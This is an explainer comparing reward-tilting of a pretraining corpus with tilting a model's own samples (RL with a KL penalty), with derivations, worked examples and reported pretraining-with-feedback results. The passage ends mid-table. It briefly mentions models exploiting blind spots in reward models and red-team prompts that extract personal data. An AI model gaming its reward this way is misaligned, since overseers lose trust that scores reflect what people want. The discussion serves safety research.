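# Tilting the training corpus versus tilting a model's own samples

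## What does it mean to tilt a corpus, or to tilt a model's own samples?

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing text, called the corpus, most of which people wrote. The corpus contains a lot of text that developers don't want the model to reproduce, such as falsehoods, insults, private addresses and buggy code. So they push the model towards some kinds of text and away from others, in two broad ways.

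Corpus tilting means training on existing, mostly human-written text, and weighting, labeling or selecting each piece by how desirable it is. Own-sample tilting means scoring text the model writes, then training the model to produce more of what scored well and less of what scored badly. The word "tilt" comes from statistics, where exponential tilting means multiplying each outcome's probability by an exponential factor and then rescaling.

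### A model as a distribution over texts

Mathematically, a language model is a probability distribution: it gives every possible text x a probability π(x), and these probabilities add up to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from this view, and it makes the two kinds of tilting easy to compare. No model stores a separate number for every text, of course. It works through tokens (words or fragments of words) and multiplies:

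π(x) = π(x₁) · π(x₂ | x₁) · π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Each factor is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Because of this structure, a model can efficiently draw a text at random from its distribution, one token at a time, and compute the probability of any given text.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, fits the model's distribution π_θ to the corpus by maximum likelihood. It adjusts the parameters θ to make the corpus as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log π_θ(x) over the corpus texts. The negative of this sum is the cross-entropy loss. The corpus can be treated as a sample from a larger, unknown distribution p_data of the text that people produce. The objective does not distinguish good text from bad, so a perfect fit would reproduce p_data with all its frequencies. If one in ten replies on the internet is polite, one in ten of the model's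 replies will be polite too.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model, usually on far less data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which has been fine-tuned, answers in two sentences and stops. One kind of fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning, uses maximum likelihood again, on a small set of example answers. Another kind is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and is adjusted according to their scores.

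That score is the reward, r(x), a number that represents how desirable a text is. A classifier, a judge model, a fixed rule or a person can supply it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used the negative of an automatic classifier's toxicity score for each sentence, and for Python code they used the negative of the number of style violations per character. Any such number is a stand-in for what people want, and a fault in it will carry over into the model whether developers tilt the corpus or the model's own samples.

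A rollout is a text that the model in training generates and the reward function then scores. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the learner is called a policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic loop, which runs the current policy to get a batch of rollouts, adds up their rewards, changes the parameters to make the better ones more likely, and repeats with the changed policy.

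### The tilting formula

Take any starting distribution and call it the base. The tilted distribution is

tilted(x) = base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The temperature β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the reward changes the base distribution. Z is the sum of base(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a complaint, a curt one with probability 0.9 and a polite one with probability 0.1. The curt reply has reward 0 and the polite one has reward 1. With β = 1, the curt reply keeps its weight of 0.9, because exp(0) = 1, and the polite one goes from 0.1 to 0.1 × 2.718, or 0.272. The total Z is 1.172. Dividing by it leaves the polite reply with a probability of 0.23. Other temperatures give very different results:

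| β | Probability of the polite reply after tilting |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 |

Only differences in reward affect the tilted distribution. Adding 5 to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor, which Z cancels. Two texts with equal rewards keep their relative proportions from the base, so tilting preserves the variety among them. A text with zero probability in the base stays at zero however high its reward. Lambert makes this last point in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture on the same subject as his book, by saying that the tilt stays inside the support of the reference model.

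These properties separate tilting from plain reward maximisation. A model trained just to maximise its average reward would end up producing only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even with a flawless reward function. Tilting approaches it only as β shrinks towards zero. Tilting to enforce a hard rule sets the base probability of every text that breaks the rule to zero and rescales the rest. In the resulting filtered distribution, the permitted texts keep their relative frequencies.

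The formula works with almost any base distribution. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states it for an arbitrary reference distribution and applies it to both a generator's outputs and its random input noise. For language models, the two natural choices of base are the corpus distribution p_data and the pretrained model π₀, and the resulting targets differ to the extent that π₀ differs from p_data.

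### Who supplies the texts

Corpus tilting starts from texts that people wrote before training began. The most literal way to apply the formula is to multiply each passage's contribution to the likelihood objective by exp(r(x)/β), so that a passage whose reward is higher by β counts about 2.7 times as much. The rest is ordinary maximum likelihood training, and the model generates no text during it.

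In own-sample tilting, the base is still π₀, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning started. But the rollouts come from the current model, which moves further from π₀ as training goes on.

Reinforcement learning has terms for this contrast. Offline training uses a set of texts that stays fixed during training. On-policy training uses texts sampled from the current model. Some methods fall between the two, with the learner storing rollouts from its earlier versions and training on all of them. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning also say "on-policy" for text from an earlier checkpoint of the same model. In the strict sense, on-policy texts change whenever the model does, so mistakes that the model has stopped making drop out of the data and new ones appear.

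"Offline" does not mean "human-written". A fixed file of text that a model generated last month is offline data as well.

Neither method is tied to one stage of training. Developers can weight a corpus during pretraining, as Korbak and colleagues did, or select good examples for fine-tuning afterwards. Tilting a model's own samples normally has to wait until the model can write something worth rewarding. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, there are so many possible outputs that a model with random parameters has almost no chance of producing a good one.

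### The two directions of KL divergence

A real model will not match its target exactly, so training needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on which distribution comes first.

Forward KL: KL(target || model) = average, over texts drawn from the target, of log [target(x) / model(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(model || target) = average, over texts drawn from the model, of log [model(x) / target(x)]

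Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, but they penalize different errors. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model that misses something the target contains. In the example of the two replies, setting β to about 0.455 makes the tilted target an even split. A model that gives the polite reply once in a thousand times then has a forward KL of 2.76 (in natural logarithms) and a reverse KL of 0.69. If the polite reply gets rarer still, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL never goes above 0.693.

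With β = 0.1, the target gives the curt reply only about once in 2,400 times. A model that splits its replies evenly now has a forward KL of 0.69 and a reverse KL of 3.21, because reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for producing what the target makes unlikely. Researchers call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. These labels describe what happens when the model is too limited to match the target. A single bell curve fitted to a target with two humps will stretch across both under forward KL and settle on one under reverse KL.

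Textbook accounts pair forward KL with training on a corpus and reverse KL with reinforcement learning, because a corpus provides samples from p_data but not the probability that p_data gives to any particular text. Without those probabilities, nobody can compute the KL divergence itself, as Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle*. But forward KL equals the cross-entropy minus a term that doesn't depend on the model, so we can minimise it by minimising cross-entropy, which needs only samples. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025), a blog post, proves that within a broad family of divergences, the f-divergences, forward KL is the only one whose gradient can be estimated from samples alone. The same argument holds when the samples are weighted by reward.

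For a tilted model, by contrast, the target probability of any text is easy to calculate up to the unknown constant Z, as π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), but sampling is hard. The tilt applies to whole texts and the model generates one token at a time, so choosing the next token correctly would require the average of exp(r/β) over every possible continuation. Reverse KL avoids this problem because it averages over texts from the model being trained, and the unknown Z only adds a constant that doesn't affect the gradient. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting away from π₀ minimises exactly this reverse KL. Without the penalty it no longer does, and Lambert reports that several prominent recipes from 2026 omit the penalty.

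The pairing is a convention, though, because where the training texts come from and which divergence to minimise are separate choices. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for training a small "student" model to match a larger "teacher", with a setting for each choice. One setting is the fraction of training texts that the student writes itself, from none to all, and the other is the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. Forward KL on the student's own texts is an ordinary combination in this method.

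Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, prove that a model's own samples are also enough to minimise any f-divergence to a reward-tilted target, including forward KL, provided each sample gets the right weight. For forward KL that weight is target(x)/model(x). A simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples from the model, keeps only the outputs that pass a test, and trains on those with the ordinary likelihood objective. This amounts to minimising forward KL to a tilted version of the model that produced the samples. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, showed that a likelihood objective and a reinforcement learning objective can share an optimum while minimising opposite directions of KL. They could sample from their target because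 their reward was closeness to a known correct sentence. Large language models rarely have such a reward, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) still treats exact sampling from the target as intractable and approximates forward KL within small groups of outputs.

### Coverage, exposure bias and disposition

Comparisons between the two methods turn largely on three properties of the models that come out of them.

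Coverage is how much probability a distribution gives to the texts that matter, including rare ones. Chen and colleagues measure it by the share of the target's texts that are at least N times less likely under the model than under the target. A smaller share means better coverage.

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model to predict the next token after correct text and having it generate from its own output, mistakes included. Ranzato and colleagues argued that this mismatch, which arises from maximum likelihood training, causes errors to accumulate during generation. The amount of harm is disputed, and *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites studies on both sides before arguing that the accumulation is real.

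A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, including ones not seen in training. For example, a model that stays polite with a new kind of customer, in a new language, has something closer to a disposition than a model that has only learned polite replies to the complaints it trained on.

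## Do the two methods aim at the same distribution?

Tilting the corpus and tilting the model's own samples aim at the same distribution only if the pretrained model reproduces the corpus distribution exactly. A few lines of algebra show this for reward-weighted maximum likelihood, the standard way to tilt the corpus, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the standard way to tilt the model's own samples. The algebra treats each text as a single item with one reward.

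### The target of reward-weighted likelihood

Averaged over the corpus distribution, the reward-weighted log-likelihood to maximise is

J(θ) = Σ p_data(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · log π_θ(x)

where the sum runs over all texts. Let Z_corpus be the sum of p_data(x) · exp(r(x)/β), and let q_corpus(x) be the tilted corpus, p_data(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z_corpus. The factor in front of the logarithm is then Z_corpus · q_corpus(x), which gives

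J(θ) = Z_corpus · Σ q_corpus(x) · log π_θ(x)

Adding and subtracting log q_corpus(x) inside the sum splits it in two:

J(θ) = Z_corpus · [ Σ q_corpus(x) · log q_corpus(x) − Σ q_corpus(x) · log (q_corpus(x) / π_θ(x)) ]

The first sum doesn't contain θ, so training can't change it. The second is the forward KL divergence, KL(q_corpus || π_θ). Z_corpus is a positive constant, so maximising J means minimising this divergence, and a model that could fit any distribution would match the tilted corpus distribution, q_corpus.

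*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) starts from reward maximisation and arrives at a weighted likelihood objective. Its method trains simulated robots and animated characters on logged behaviour. The target is the policy that improves most on the one that produced the log while staying within a fixed KL distance of it. This is the logged policy tilted by the exponential of the advantage, which is how much more reward an action brought than the average from the same situation. Fitting a neural network to this target by forward KL gives weighted maximum likelihood. So the tilted corpus also maximises reward under a KL constraint, with the original corpus as the reference point.

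### The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Here the quantity to maximise is the average reward of the model's own texts, minus β times the divergence from the pretrained model:

J(θ) = Σ π_θ(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π_θ || π₀)

Writing the divergence out as a sum and taking −β outside gives

J(θ) = −β · Σ π_θ(x) · [ log π_θ(x) − log π₀(x) − r(x)/β ]

The last two terms together are minus the logarithm of π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β). That product equals Z_model · q_model(x), where q_model is the tilted model and Z_model its normalising constant. Therefore

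J(θ) = β · log Z_model − β · KL(π_θ || q_model)

Only the last term depends on θ, so maximising J means minimising the reverse KL to the tilted model. In their paper on KL penalties, Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) as the evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves without calculus that the tilted model is the only maximiser. The only property of KL the proof uses is that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. Dymetman notes that work on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it.

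Dividing one target by the other shows how they differ:

q_corpus(x) / q_model(x) = [ p_data(x) / π₀(x) ] · [ Z_model / Z_corpus ]

The reward cancels in the ratio of the two targets, apart from its effect on their normalizing constants. If the pretrained model gives some kind of text a tenth of its share in the corpus, relative to other texts, the tilted model has the same shortfall relative to the tilted corpus. The targets coincide only if p_data(x)/π₀(x) is the same for every text, and since both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1. The one exception is a hard filter, which gives forbidden texts a weight of zero, so the two bases need to agree only on the relative frequencies of the permitted texts.

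### A worked example with four kinds of reply

Suppose a corpus contains ordinary replies, rude replies and a few replies in which the writer admits an error. The pretrained model has learned the first two kinds well but has mostly failed to learn the admissions. It also sometimes produces garbled text, which the corpus doesn't contain. The reward multiplies the weight of rude replies by 0.1 and the weight of admissions by 10, and it applies the same factor to garbled text as to ordinary text.

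| Kind of reply | Weight | Corpus | Tilted corpus | Pretrained model | Tilted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.79 | 0.868 | 0.75 | 0.905 |
| Rude | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.024 |
| Admission of error | 10 | 0.01 | 0.110 | 0.001 | 0.012 |
| Garbled | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.059 |

The two methods produce rude replies at the same rate, because the model had learned their frequency correctly. For admissions of error, the rates differ by a factor of nine. Garbled text even becomes more common in the tilted model, because it gains some of the probability that the rude replies lose.

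This difference is part of what the reinforcement learning objective rewards. Suppose a model that matched the tilted corpus exactly were trained further, with the original pretrained model as the reference, β = 1, and rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. Its average reward would be 0.20 and its penalty 0.59, for a total of −0.39. The tilted model has a lower average reward, −0.03, but a penalty of only 0.16, for a total of −0.19. Training would therefore move the model away from the tilted corpus and cut its admissions of error from 11% to about 1%.

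A different reward could make the two distributions match. For this pretrained model, it would have to give admissions a weight of 100 and garbled text a weight of zero. In general, the reward would need an extra term, β · log(p_data(x)/π₀(x)), which nobody can compute because nobody knows p_data. A developer can more easily strengthen the tilt. Halving β squares every weight, which raises admissions to 11% and reduces rudeness to 0.2% but leaves garbled text at 5%. A stronger tilt can therefore make up for good behavior that the pretrained model produces too rarely, as long as the model produces it sometimes, but a fault such as garbled text persists until the reward can detect it.

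The exponential form of the target depends on the direction of the penalty. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for a penalty of KL(π₀ || π_θ), the reverse of the usual order, as β · π₀(x) / (c − r(x)), where c is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to one. With the rewards from the example and β = 1, admissions of error would make up 61% of replies instead of 1.2%. This penalty is large when the model stops doing what the pretrained model does often, but very small when it does more of what the pretrained model does rarely.

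### Fitting errors

A real model trained towards the tilted corpus's distribution will not match it exactly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how language models deviate from the distribution they are trained on. The true probabilities of human sentences are unknown, so they trained one model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated it as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. They then trained new models on a million sentences sampled from the first model and compared the new models' probabilities with the first model's.

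The new models gave too little probability to sentences from the language, especially rarer ones, and too much to ill-formed sentences. After about five passes through the data, one model matched the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly but still underestimated those of sentences it hadn't seen. More data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. These models were small by today's standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but its direction matches the faults of the pretrained model in the example.

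A model fitted to the tilted corpus would therefore also produce some garbled text, and fewer admissions of error than 11%. Giving an example ten times the weight adds no new examples, so the model still has to generalise from the same few. The two methods still differ, because the target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty includes the pretrained model's errors and the target of reward-weighted likelihood does not. A model trained with reward-weighted likelihood falls short of its target, and fitting a model by reinforcement learning may add further errors to those already in the target.

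### Weighting sentences is different from weighting texts

The derivation of the tilted corpus gave each complete text one weight, but in practice developers often score smaller units. In their pretraining experiments, Korbak and colleagues multiplied the log-probability of each sentence, or each line of code, by the exponential of that unit's reward. This has a different optimum from weighting complete texts, because each unit's weight leaves out the reward of everything that comes later.

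A two-sentence text is enough to show the difference. The first sentence is either a or b, with equal probability, and both have weight 1. After a, the second sentence always has weight 1. After b, it has weight 1 with probability 0.1 and weight 0.1 otherwise. So b, like the opening of an insult, is harmless in itself but is usually followed by something bad.

Whole-text tilting multiplies the two sentences' weights together. Texts that start with *a* keep their probability of 0.5. Texts that start with *b* have a total weight of 0.5 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 0.095. After rescaling, *a* has a probability of 0.5/0.595, or about 0.84.

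Sentence-by-sentence weighting gives a and b the same weight, 1, so the probability of a stays at 0.5. After b, both methods reduce the chance of a bad ending from 90% to 47%. But with sentence-by-sentence weighting the model still chooses b half the time, so about 24% of its texts end badly, compared with 8% under whole-text tilting and 45% in the original corpus.

The missing factor is the average weight of the complete texts that could follow an opening. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues show in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) that under whole-text tilting, an opening's probability is its base probability multiplied by this average. The average is 1 for a and 0.19 for b, which gives the 0.84 again. They call the factor a twist function and train a network to estimate it, because a real text has too many possible continuations to sum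 over. The same factor appears in *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) for masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens over a series of steps instead of writing from left to right. The ideal correction at each step is the expected final weight over the remaining steps.

Weights can account for the future without a twist function. Peng and colleagues weight each action by both its own reward and the reward that follows, so an action that tends to lead to low reward gets a low weight on average. Reinforcement learning on complete rollouts does the same when it scores the finished text, because an opening that often leads to a bad ending often gets a low score.

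There are still practical reasons to score sentences rather than whole documents. The toxicity classifier that Korbak and colleagues used was trained mostly on short comments, so they applied it to text of about that length. Multiplying sentence weights over a long document also produces extreme values. If each of 50 sentences has a weight of 0.9, the document's weight is only 0.005, and a few documents with weights near 1 would dominate training. But training with sentence weights targets neither the distribution of the tilted corpus nor that of the tilted model.

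### Conditional training as a posterior

Conditional training reaches a tilted corpus without weighting the loss. The developer puts a "good" label in front of each text that scores above a threshold and a "bad" label in front of the others, trains on everything with ordinary maximum likelihood, and starts generation with the "good" label. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, a doctoral thesis that includes both earlier papers, describes what this approximates. By Bayes' rule,

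p(x | good) = p_data(x) · p(good | x) / p(good)

This has the same form as the tilting formula, with internet text as the prior and the probability that the scorer labels a text "good" in place of exp(r(x)/β).

With a fixed threshold, a text's chance of being labelled "good" is either 0 or 1, so the target is the filtered corpus. In the example, if only rude replies count as bad, the "good" distribution has 98.75% ordinary replies and 1.25% admissions of error. That removes rudeness but barely raises the share of admissions, whereas the graded weights made them eleven times as common as in the corpus. Labels can reproduce the graded weights if the developer assigns them at random with the right chances. Labelling every admission "good", along with 10% of ordinary replies and 1% of rude ones, gives exactly the tilted corpus in the table. Unlike with filtering, the model also trains on the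 bad texts, under their own label, and can learn whatever else they contain.

Korbak and colleagues labeled each sentence rather than each document, which they found worked much better. For toxicity and private data, they started generation with a "good" label and then blocked the model from generating either label. For code, they blocked only the "bad" label, so the model could put "good" in front of each new line. Neither procedure samples exactly from the texts in which every sentence is good. Suppose that in the two-sentence example weight 1 means "good" and weight 0.1 means "bad". Among texts with two good sentences, 91% start with *a*. A model given "good" before each sentence still starts with *a* only half the time, because the first label carries no information about the second sentence.

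Korbak also applies the conditioning view to reinforcement learning, since the optimum of the KL-penalised objective is the pretrained model conditioned on the reward. But the thesis distinguishes this result from the stronger hypothesis that models trained with reinforcement learning in practice are best understood as conditioned versions of their base models. The algebra identifies the optimum but doesn't show how close real training gets to it.

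### Human text as a safety constraint

Staying near a base is useful because developers can never be sure that their reward function captures exactly what people want. If it did, there would be little reason to stay near any base. Korbak raises this as an objection to the conditioning view, since human text contains the biases, insults and falsehoods that developers are trying to remove, which makes staying close to it a liability. But the right reward is hard to write down for a very capable system, and it is hard to stop the system from finding an unexpected way to score well, since reward models have blind spots that training can exploit. Human text also contains a lot of information about what people value, including things no one thought to put into the reward. Korbak argues that a system that stays close to human text is more likely to act in ways people can follow, reason in human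 concepts and avoid actions that no person would consider.

The base distribution protects well against small errors in the reward but poorly against large ones, and lowering β weakens this protection. Suppose a kind of behaviour has a base probability of one in a million. Under the tilting formula, it becomes as likely as all other behaviour combined once its reward is about 13.8β too high relative to everything else, because exp(13.8) is about a million. With β = 0.1, that is an error of about 1.4 points.

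The objection still holds for faults that are common in human text. A widespread misconception has a high base probability, and a toxicity classifier gives it the same weight as the truth, so tilting preserves it. A fault that the reward detects becomes rarer but does not disappear, as with the 2% of rude replies that remain in the example. So human text works best as a constraint against behaviour that people rarely or never show, and the reward has to deal with ordinary human failings. Korbak argues that the safety benefit could follow from staying near human text, but does not test this experimentally.

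The argument is also about human text, while the penalty in reinforcement learning keeps the model near π₀. In the example, garbled replies have zero probability under the corpus but nearly 5% under the pretrained model, and the penalty does nothing to reduce that. To the extent that the base is meant to exclude behaviour no person would show, the corpus is a better base than a model's imperfect copy of it.

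The thesis treats alignment as a continuing process in which each stage's posterior becomes the next stage's prior, from pretraining with feedback to supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning. In the formula, the stages' weights multiply. If a model fitted the tilted corpus perfectly and then went through reinforcement learning with the same reward and itself as the reference, admissions of error would rise from 11% to 56% of replies. The two stages work well as successive pieces of evidence when they reward different things, but using the same reward in both counts it twice, including its mistakes.

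### Which base suits which purpose

The corpus is the better base when developers want to keep the variety and frequencies of human writing, when the corpus contains the behaviour they want but the model has learned it poorly, or when the reward doesn't penalise the model's typical errors.

The algebra leaves out a limitation of the corpus, which is only a finite sample from p_data. Korbak, Perez and Buckley note that supervised training minimises the divergence from that sample. A model that did this perfectly would only recite its training texts. Useful models instead give some probability to sentences that no one has written yet. A pretrained base model already does this, including for correct answers that appear nowhere in the corpus.

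A model is also the better base when developers want to keep skills or habits that human text rarely shows. In reinforcement learning, the reference is usually a model that has already learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to answer questions and stop when it has finished. Its distribution differs from the corpus on purpose, so tilting it towards raw internet text would undo some of that fine-tuning.

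Some methods use no informative base. The target in Norouzi and colleagues' method is proportional to exp(r(x)/β) alone, which is equivalent to using a base that gives every possible output the same probability. If the method rewarded low toxicity instead of closeness to a correct sentence, almost all of the probability would go to inoffensive strings of random characters, because these far outnumber sentences.

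*Beyond RLHF* (2025) argues that the base should not be part of the goal. It assumes that an ideal language model exists and that people comparing two replies tend to prefer the one that is more probable under that model. Preferences are then evidence about the target distribution itself. Under these assumptions, more data can't fix the usual objective. If β stays positive, π₀ keeps pulling the model away from the ideal, and if β goes to zero, the model collapses onto its highest-scoring reply. The paper proposes adding an entropy term, which rewards variety, so that the model can approach the ideal as the number of comparisons grows.

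This conflicts with Korbak's argument mainly over whether feedback can ever be complete enough to replace the base. The proof of convergence in *Beyond RLHF* requires that the preferences follow its assumed formula and that the replies people compare cover what the ideal model would write. Both conditions may hold well enough for a narrow task with plenty of comparisons. But when an assistant faces requests nobody anticipated, the feedback will contain no information about some replies, and for those the model has to fall back on its base.

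### When the base includes model-written text

So far p_data has meant text that people wrote. Corpora now also contain text from earlier models, some collected by accident and some generated for training. Suppose half of the corpus in the example comes from the pretrained model in the table. Admissions of error then make up 0.55% of the corpus and garbled replies 2.45%. Tilting with the same weights gives 6.3% admissions and 2.8% garbled text, compared with 11% and none for the purely human corpus. The mixed corpus therefore has some of the model's gaps and faults, which the human corpus did not have.

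Training the next model on such a corpus adds more fitting error. The experiment by LeBrun and colleagues is a direct example, because they trained new models entirely on another model's output. If this training were repeated over several generations without selection, errors like those they found would tend to accumulate.

Developers usually do select, though. If they kept only the model-written texts that scored well, the new corpus comes partly from a tilted model. This can improve the base, for example when a reliable test has removed wrong answers. But a model pretrained on this corpus is no longer a purely human prior, so staying close to it is harder to justify as a safety constraint. Any errors the earlier reward missed are now in the base, and a later KL penalty will discourage training from removing them.

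In the limiting case where every text in the corpus is a sample from π₀, p_data equals π₀ and the two methods have the same target distribution. Their objectives then differ only in the direction of the KL divergence.

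## How is a corpus tilted, and what has that achieved?

Roboticists weighted records of past behaviour by reward long before anyone did the same to a text corpus. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robots to learn movements from immediate rewards, but a physical machine can't try random movements until one works. They used what they called reward-weighted regression, which fits a model to actions the robot has already taken and gives more weight to the better-rewarded ones.

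Norouzi and colleagues used exponentiated rewards to train speech recognisers and translation systems. For each correct sentence, their method picks a number of edits at random, then draws a sentence that many edits away and trains on it by maximum likelihood. Each extra edit lowers a sentence's weight, but far more sentences lie at larger distances. The method improved accuracy on both tasks. With the best settings, training rarely used an unedited sentence.

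Peng and colleagues' advantage-weighted regression adds a prediction of the reward. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) describes the method as alternating between collecting new data and running two regressions on all the data stored so far. One regression predicts the reward to expect in each situation, and the other fits the policy to the stored actions, weighted by advantage. Developers pretraining on a fixed corpus can keep the two regressions and skip the data collection.

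### Five ways to use a score in pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared five such objectives with ordinary maximum likelihood. All five start from a reward R(s) for each segment s, where a segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code.

**Filtering** drops every document whose average reward falls below a threshold t and trains on the rest with maximum likelihood. The researchers made several passes over the remaining documents to keep the number of training tokens the same.

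**Conditional training** uses the "good" and "bad" labels from the previous section, with t as the threshold. The researchers left 1% of segments unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability.

**Unlikelihood training** uses ordinary likelihood for segments above the threshold and a penalty for the others:

Σ over good segments of log π(s) + α · Σ over tokens in bad segments of log(1 − π(token))

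Each probability depends on the preceding text, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

**Reward-weighted regression** multiplies each segment's log-likelihood by exp(R(s)/β).

**Advantage-weighted regression** replaces R(s) in that weight with R(s) − V, where V is the segment's reward as predicted by an extra output on the same network. The model learns V alongside the text by minimising the squared error between V and R(s).

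Unlikelihood training doesn't aim at a tilted distribution. Suppose two tokens follow some opening equally often in the corpus, but one of them does so only in bad segments. Weighting bad segments by 0.1 leaves that token with a probability of 9%, while the unlikelihood objective pushes its probability to zero. The objective also penalises every harmless word in an insulting sentence, which may explain some of the damage it did to general ability in the toxicity experiment.

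With advantage weighting, once V correctly predicts that a sentence is an insult, the rest of the sentence has an advantage near zero and therefore a weight near one. The model then trains on those words about as strongly as on clean text, and the reward mainly affects the words that made the insult predictable.

### Results from small models

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each, in separate experiments on toxic language, personal data and Python style. The first two experiments used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a large public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files. The researchers then scored 4,096 texts generated by each model, using the same automatic scorers that had supplied the rewards. A low score therefore shows agreement with the scorer, and this test would not reveal the scorer's own errors.

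They also estimated the forward KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model, to each small model, as a rough measure of general ability. This measure favours models trained, like GPT-3, by plain maximum likelihood.

The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after plain pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, a thirteenfold reduction. Conditional training also had the best trade-off between score and KL on toxicity and Python style, and no other objective beat it on both measures for personal data. Filtering also did well and gave the best scores on Python style, but it reduced general ability more than any other objective on personal data and Python style. Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot and the other two faults only slightly. Both weighted regressions improved the scores only slightly and still made the models less capable.

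The researchers then fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-data models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These are the average results:

| Pretraining objective | GLUE score, toxicity models | GLUE score, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain maximum likelihood | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
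| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so reward-weighted regression on toxicity lost most of the benefit of pretraining. Conditional training lost almost nothing in prose. On HumanEval, a test of writing working code, conditional training did worse than plain pretraining and no better than filtering or either weighted regression.

Low scores on ordinary samples don't guarantee good behaviour under attack. The researchers had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts likely to draw out bad text, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. By the end, conditional training still did up to ten times better than plain pretraining on toxicity and personal data. But for every objective, the amount of bad output kept rising, with no clear sign of levelling off.

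The results were less favourable to conditional training when each model faced the single most effective prompt against it. The conditionally trained model still did much better on toxicity, where its replies had an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.96 for the plain model. But it did worse on personal data, revealing 0.058 items per character to the plain model's 0.036. The prompts that worked on it were lists of near-identical email addresses. A "good" label at the start of the text evidently did little when the prompt made another address the obvious continuation.

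### Why did the weighted regressions do badly?

Exponential weights have a statistical cost. When a few texts count for much more than the others, training depends heavily on their accidental details. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, here as a share of the whole dataset:

effective share = (mean weight)² / mean squared weight

The effective share is 100% when all weights are equal. In the earlier worked example, ordinary replies made up 79% of the corpus and had a weight of 1, rude replies made up 20% and had a weight of 0.1, and admissions of error made up 1% and had a weight of 10. The mean weight is 0.91 and the mean squared weight is 1.792, so the effective share is 0.91²/1.792, or about 46%. A weighted average over a million replies is then roughly as noisy as a plain average over 460,000. Halving β squares the weights and cuts the effective share to about 3%.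 For a filter, the effective share is the share of the data that it keeps. Conditional training gives every text full weight, which helps to explain why it preserved general ability.

The published settings rule out a low effective share as the reason reward-weighted regression did poorly on toxicity, though it may explain other weak regression results. Rewards ranged from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the weights ranged only from 0.37 to 1. The effective share therefore can't fall below 79% for any mix of sentences. Because few sentences are toxic, it was probably close to 100%.

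The settings point to the opposite problem, a tilt that was too weak. The thresholds and values of β in the paper imply this treatment of individual sentences:

| Sentence | Label in conditional training | Weight in reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity 0.0001 | good | 0.9999 |
| Toxicity 0.01 | bad | 0.99 |
| Toxicity 0.5 | bad | 0.61 |
| Toxicity 1 | bad | 0.37 |
| One item of personal data in 100 characters | bad | 0.999 |

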